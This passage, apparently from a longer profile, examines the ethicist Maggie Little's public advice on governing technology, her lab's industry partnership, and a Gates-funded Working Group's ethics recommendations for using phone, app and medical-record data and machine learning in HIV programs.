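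The defender could add that Groves wrote of "organizations", not technology companies. Hospitals, government agencies and universities use AI too. One of his examples is the use of digital medical records to train machine learning systems, and he asks what bioethicists should tell patients about it. Digital ethicists may find work most easily in places like these, where people already consult ethicists.

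These replies make the analogy more plausible but don't remove the main difficulty. Tuskegee and Quinlan created pressure that frameworks alone might not have created, and digital ethicists will probably also need laws or contracts that require someone to consult them. This makes DeNardis's attention to governance seem at least as important as training ethicists. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, borrowed a different part of bioethics in February 2026, when it launched an AI ethics council inspired by the President's Council on Bioethics, according to Catholic World Report's *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (2026). Such a council can publish advice without any company's permission, but companies are free to ignore it.

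Legal power would not guarantee good judgment either. The ethics review boards in Little's work on pregnancy had the authority that digital ethicists lack, and for decades they used it to keep pregnant women out of even low-risk studies. A digital ethicist with a veto could make the same mistake by blocking a useful medical tool because its risks were easier to see than the harm of doing without it.

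## Little's public advice on governing data and AI

Little gave most of her recorded advice on technology at conferences between 2020 and 2022. The talks were short and she shared the stage each time, so she stated clear positions but gave few detailed arguments. The most detailed advice comes from a project on HIV data and AI that she co-led, although its conclusions are those of an 18-member group, not hers alone.

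### Accuracy, values and markets

In 2020 Little spoke about technology in government at a conference of the think tank New America. She said that before anyone has agreed on ethical norms for new technologies, officials have to decide whether to use them. According to Ethics Lab's *Public Interest Technology & Responsive Government*, she wanted people who work on data analytics to see themselves as "ethical stewards of privacy, justice, and trust". She also asked how to start moral conversations by "calling people in" instead of calling them out, and gave her workshops with CSET as an example.

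The following year NIST, the US standards agency, held its first workshop on a framework for managing the risks of AI. Little moderated a panel on how to measure whether AI is trustworthy, according to NIST (2021). She called accuracy standards "huge and important" but warned the agency not to leave people thinking that "if you're good on that, you're good on any ethical deployment", as Ethics Lab's *Director Maggie Little brings ethicist’s perspective to NIST’s first AI Risk Management* reports. Accuracy can make a bad use worse. For example, a government that wants to identify protesters would do more harm with accurate face recognition.

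Little made her best-known remark on the subject, "You can't just engineer it away", at the Unfinished Live conference in 2021. The panel was about Web3, a loose name for online services that run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. In the transcript, Unfinished's *It's a never-ending process*, she describes an "engineering fallacy", the belief that good enough technical specifications will prevent every problem, including those caused by bad actors. She credits her colleague Jonathan Healey with the point that this fails because no designer can predict how people will behave together. She says builders therefore also need "north stars of values", including decisions about what they will not do, and outside regulation, since a platform isn't a "moon colony".

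Perry Chen, the founder of Kickstarter, hoped that online networks would compete to govern themselves well, because users can leave a badly run one. Little said that humanity had "run that experiment for 20,000 years" and that it had failed. When Chen explained that he meant people leaving networks they dislike, not Wall Street, she answered that people often choose communities that are good for them and terrible for outsiders. This argument is better than the historical one, because competition may reward the network that treats its users best, but the people it harms may not be users and so can't leave it.

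In Little's view, legitimacy and accountability start to matter when a technology has power, and public participation is then one of the best ways to provide them. She didn't want all software to be democratic. She said she had an app for picking pizza slices and did not care whether anyone had consulted the public about its code. She did not say how much power a technology must have before legitimacy and accountability matter.

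Little closed by saying, "If you build it, you're responsible for what it does." She was endorsing a more modest point made by the moderator, Andrew McLaughlin, that builders can't treat governance as somebody else's problem. McLaughlin had already raised the hard case of cryptography, which protects dissidents but also helps criminals launder money. Taken literally, Little's rule would make its inventors answerable for both uses.

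Little returned to Web3 at a panel in September 2022. The moderator, Hendrix (2022), published the transcript in *Digital Governance and the State of Democracy*. Little agreed that a few companies hold too much power but denied that full decentralization is always the answer. She also called utopian reasoning "incredibly dangerous". The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson defended utopian ideas because some ideas that sound crazy succeed. Little replied that she had nothing against radical ideas but objected to plans for a society that has no problems "and yet is still populated by humans", because she knew of no way to get there without breaking everything. She preferred to include more people in design and to give experienced regulators more power.

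### Work with Project Liberty

Little also told the 2022 audience that technology companies should work with ethicists who are happy to deal with technical detail and keep "the bottom line" in mind. Her own lab, Ethics Lab, does this kind of work, and its *Real-World Collaborations* lists a current project with Amplica Labs and Project Liberty called Building Value-Centered Technology.

Project Liberty promotes social networks that give users control of their data. Its founder and main backer is the businessman Frank McCourt, for whom Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy is named. Project Liberty says Amplica's president is also part of McCourt's company, McCourt Global. Project Liberty's foundation supports a grant program on technology policy at the McCourt School. Ethics Lab does not say who pays for its work with Project Liberty and Amplica, or what that work has changed.

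The objection to such partnerships is that a company gains credibility from a university ethicist whether or not it takes her advice. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work in the Production* (2025) cites research in which business priorities and power differences shaped ethics work inside companies, and staff felt they lacked support. An outside academic can leave more easily than an employee, but she may never learn what the company decided afterward. Little argues for partnership because the alternative is adding ethics to a finished product, which she said "works about as well as you might expect".

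Her 2022 talk offers some evidence for both sides. At a session for the McCourt Institute, with McCourt in the audience, she said that decentralized technology is not the same as democracy. That was a real challenge to a project that relies on decentralization. But she also exempted the people in the room from her criticism. The Lab could answer the objection better by publishing its advice and what its partners did about it.

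### The HIV guidance

Little's project on HIV data is much better documented. She led it with Charles Holmes, a physician at Georgetown's Center for Innovation in Global Health, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The project brought together a Working Group, which set out its advice in *Recommendations on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data & Analytics* (2024). Ethics Lab announced the recommendations in February 2025, and Georgetown's health law institute, the O'Neill Institute (2025), published them that October.

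The 18 members included officials from the health ministries of Mozambique and South Africa, staff of the World Health Organization, HIV doctors, computer scientists and advocates living with HIV. Will Fleisher of the Center for Digital Ethics was a member, as was Jen Gennai of Google, who had moderated the panel after Little's at the NIST workshop. The group held three online workshops, each with three half-day sessions.

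By listed affiliation, at least eleven members came from American organizations and three from African ones. Much of the guidance concerns Africa, so this balance is awkward for a group that wanted the people most affected by a decision to have a say in it. Control over African health data is currently disputed. For example, *Data-Driven HIV Humanitarianism, Data Colonialism, and Data Ethics* (Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths, 2026) discusses HIV programs in sub-Saharan Africa in terms of colonialism.

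HIV programs need to know where to send mobile testing units and which patients are likely to stop treatment. Their current information is often old. Population surveys may happen once every five years, and field staff identify "hot spots", where transmission is more likely, by hand. Phones, apps and electronic records could provide newer information, so the Working Group examined five scenarios based on the kinds of projects that were under way or under discussion:

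| Scenario | Data | What the model looks for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Public posts, with times and locations | Posts that suggest risky behavior | The health authority gets a list of hot spots |
| Dating app | Number and timing of messages, accounts contacted | Users at higher risk of getting HIV | The app sends them health messages |
| Medical records | Clinicians' notes and clinical data | Patients likely to stop treatment | Clinic staff see a warning and offer support |
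| Medication reminders | Whether patients read and answer texts, plus medical records | Patients likely to miss treatment | The service offers help and asks about notifying partners |
| Mobile phones | Times, locations and contacts of calls and texts | Phones whose owners may be at higher risk | The health authority gets a list of hot spots |

### A risk score for every SIM card

The phone scenario raised the most serious privacy concerns. In it, researchers ask people at places such as HIV testing clinics for their HIV status, answers to a survey about sexual behavior, and permission to collect their phone's metadata for a time. The metadata shows when and where they made or received each call and text, and which phone was at the other end, but not what anyone said. The researchers also collect metadata from those other phones, and the scenario includes no step for asking their owners' permission.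 A machine learning model then searches for patterns of phone use associated with a high risk of getting HIV.

If the model works, the government makes an agreement with a mobile phone company. The company runs the model on the records of every SIM card in the country and attaches a risk score to each card's anonymous ID. It then locates all calls and texts to and from the high-risk cards, combines the locations by area, and sends the health authority a list of hot spots that it can update.

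The health authority therefore sees only area-level data, while the company holds the scores and movements of individual phones. The Working Group considered keeping individual data from the government a strong advantage. Whether the government can get that data depends on its relationship with the company, and the company might find its own uses for the scores. Phone records fall under telecommunications rules, which protect people less than health privacy rules do.

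Removing names does not solve the problem. If a phone is in the same place almost every evening, that place is probably its owner's home, and anyone who finds out who lives there can put a name to the risk score. Someone could also match the records against another dataset that contains names. The Working Group cites a study in which four data points were sometimes enough to identify a person in an anonymized dataset, and it concluded that true anonymization no longer exists.

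Combined data can be dangerous too. Members described a project in Malawi which found that anonymized call records could reveal large gatherings where COVID-19 might spread. A bitterly contested election was due that year, and the government could have used the same records to find political gatherings, so the project did not go ahead. Members also knew of police who wanted to arrest sex workers using data that aid groups had gathered to offer them HIV services.

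The Working Group was especially wary of tracking with no end date. Many programs tracked phones during the COVID-19 pandemic, but under an official emergency, which brings strict criteria for when such measures must stop. The HIV epidemic has no foreseeable end, so the tracking could continue under future governments that respect privacy less. The tracking could also set a precedent for other uses, and phone owners would have no choice whether to take part.

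Even so, the Working Group did not reject the phone program outright. It said the risks can be prohibitive where politics is volatile and legal protections are fragile. One weakness of this position is that it leaves a health ministry to judge its own trustworthiness, but a ban would also have covered countries with strong courts and independent regulators.

### Giving up some accuracy

Machine learning brings its own problems, including bias. The Working Group gives the example of a COVID-19 model meant to predict where people would accept vaccines, so that scarce doses would not be wasted. It may instead have predicted which areas had more money, education and health care. Using it could have sent more vaccine to people already better off. Clinicians' notes have a similar flaw, because nurses at well-funded clinics have more time to write them.

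Some models are so complex that even their designers don't fully know which variables drive the predictions. This makes bias harder to find, and people can't effectively appeal a decision that nobody can explain. The Working Group therefore recommends using interpretable models, which experts can examine to find out which variables matter, wherever possible. Where they aren't workable, it advises researchers to consider giving up some accuracy to make a model easier to interpret, and reviewers to ask whether an opaque model's extra accuracy is worth the added risk.

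A stricter piece of advice is that projects should not use a model they cannot audit. An audit examines the model's training data, the developers' methods, and the measure of success they set for it. Audits continue after launch because a model's performance can decline. Developers of academic and commercial models often don't release the information needed for an audit, so the rule would exclude many ready-made products.

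This advice develops the distinction Little drew at NIST between an accurate system and an appropriate one. But accuracy also matters morally, because a slightly less accurate model based on phone data might send a testing unit to the wrong neighborhood, and one based on medical records could miss a patient who is about to stop treatment. Little's work on pregnancy was largely about such overlooked harms of not acting. The Working Group asks reviewers to compare each proposal with less intrusive ways to get the same health benefit, but offers no method for deciding how much accuracy to give up.

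### The seven requirements

The Working Group agreed on seven requirements for responsible projects:

1. Consider ethics while the idea is still taking shape, with advice from data scientists, an ethicist and community members.
2. Involve the affected community throughout, from the first design to any decision to end the program.
3. Build values such as fairness and interpretability into the model.
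4. Protect the data with an independent governance board, and plan when to destroy it.
5. Get approval from an ethics review board for research that links personal data to other sensitive data.
6. Evaluate the ethics of a program before adopting it.
7. Tell the public what data the program collects and why. A notice in an app's terms and conditions does not count.

Evaluating programs is probably the most important of these. Health research usually needs ethical approval, but there is less of a tradition of reviewing the program that follows. Yet a program can cover a whole population indefinitely without their consent, while a study should involve only consenting participants for a limited time. The Working Group adds that if the program would be wrong, the research leading to it is probably unjustified too.

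The guidance has no legal force. Its most practical recommendation is that funders require an ethics risk assessment with every full proposal, which would give ethicists some of the leverage they lack in technology companies. The Working Group also wants funders to pay for ethics advisers and review board training, since many boards lack the expertise to judge these projects. The need seems real, especially in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, but the money could also benefit groups like Ethics Lab.

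The Working Group could not solve the problem of informed consent. It wanted consent for the research in all five scenarios but doubted that people could understand what they were agreeing to. They would need to know what data the researchers collect, what score a model might give them, who might later obtain it, and how someone could identify them. The Working Group advised asking for consent repeatedly and letting people withdraw, and called for research on better explanations. If better explanations don't work, its standard would seem to rule out some of these studies, but it did not draw that conclusion.

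### A more critical view of prediction

Two years before the date on the guidance, *Predictive analytics in HIV surveillance require new approaches to data ethics* (Molldrem, Smith and McClelland, 2022) criticized two American projects that resemble the scenarios. In South Carolina, researchers linked information about people with HIV to health records and more than 25 state datasets to predict who would drop out of care. The model used histories of imprisonment, mental health treatment and childhood contact with social services. In Illinois, researchers used genetic data from the virus and other state records to forecast which clusters of infections would grow fastest.

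The critics share many of the Working Group's worries, including misuse by police and the spread of data beyond its original purpose. They point out that both states criminalize some conduct by people with HIV, which neither research team mentioned. They also say nobody had yet shown that this kind of targeting improves public health.

The Working Group worries mainly that a risk score may be biased or reach the wrong people, while Molldrem and colleagues think even a correct, confidential score can do harm by marking someone as a bad patient. They ask whether staff treat that person differently and whether the person can challenge the label. These questions are serious in the medical records scenario because the warning goes straight to the staff who treat the patient.

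They also propose giving individuals more power by trying out opt-outs and "dynamic consent" in public health programs as well as in research. Dynamic consent would let people change their choices over time. The Working Group wants programs to disclose what choices people have but does not require an opt-out. One argument against opt-outs is that the people who most need help might be the most likely to leave, which would make the predictions worse. But leaving may be sensible where police can use HIV data against them.

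South Carolina's researchers consulted a community advisory board, but Molldrem and colleagues thought people with HIV should have had a much larger role. A project could formally meet the Working Group's second requirement through the same kind of consultation.

### Uptake, and newer kinds of AI

Little's lab and its partners held a webinar on the guidance for officials, advocates and researchers in October 2025, according to the Georgetown Center for Innovation in Global Health's *Webinar Recap*. The trade publication Inside Health Policy reported the seven requirements. There seems to be no public evidence yet that a funder or health ministry has adopted them. Governments can also use other advice, such as the HIV Law Commission's *Guidance on the rights-based and ethical use of digital technologies*, which includes a practical checklist.

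Little has said much less in public about generative AI. Ethics Lab has posted no talk by her on it since 2023, and its posts since then are about courses, new staff and the HIV guidance. However, the Working Group's rule on audits would greatly limit the use of generative AI. For example, a clinic could now use a commercial language model to search clinicians' notes for signs that a patient may stop treatment. The companies that make the leading models do not release their full training data, so a program that followed the rule strictly could not use them. A model with downloadable weights might also fail, because its developer may keep the training data secret too.
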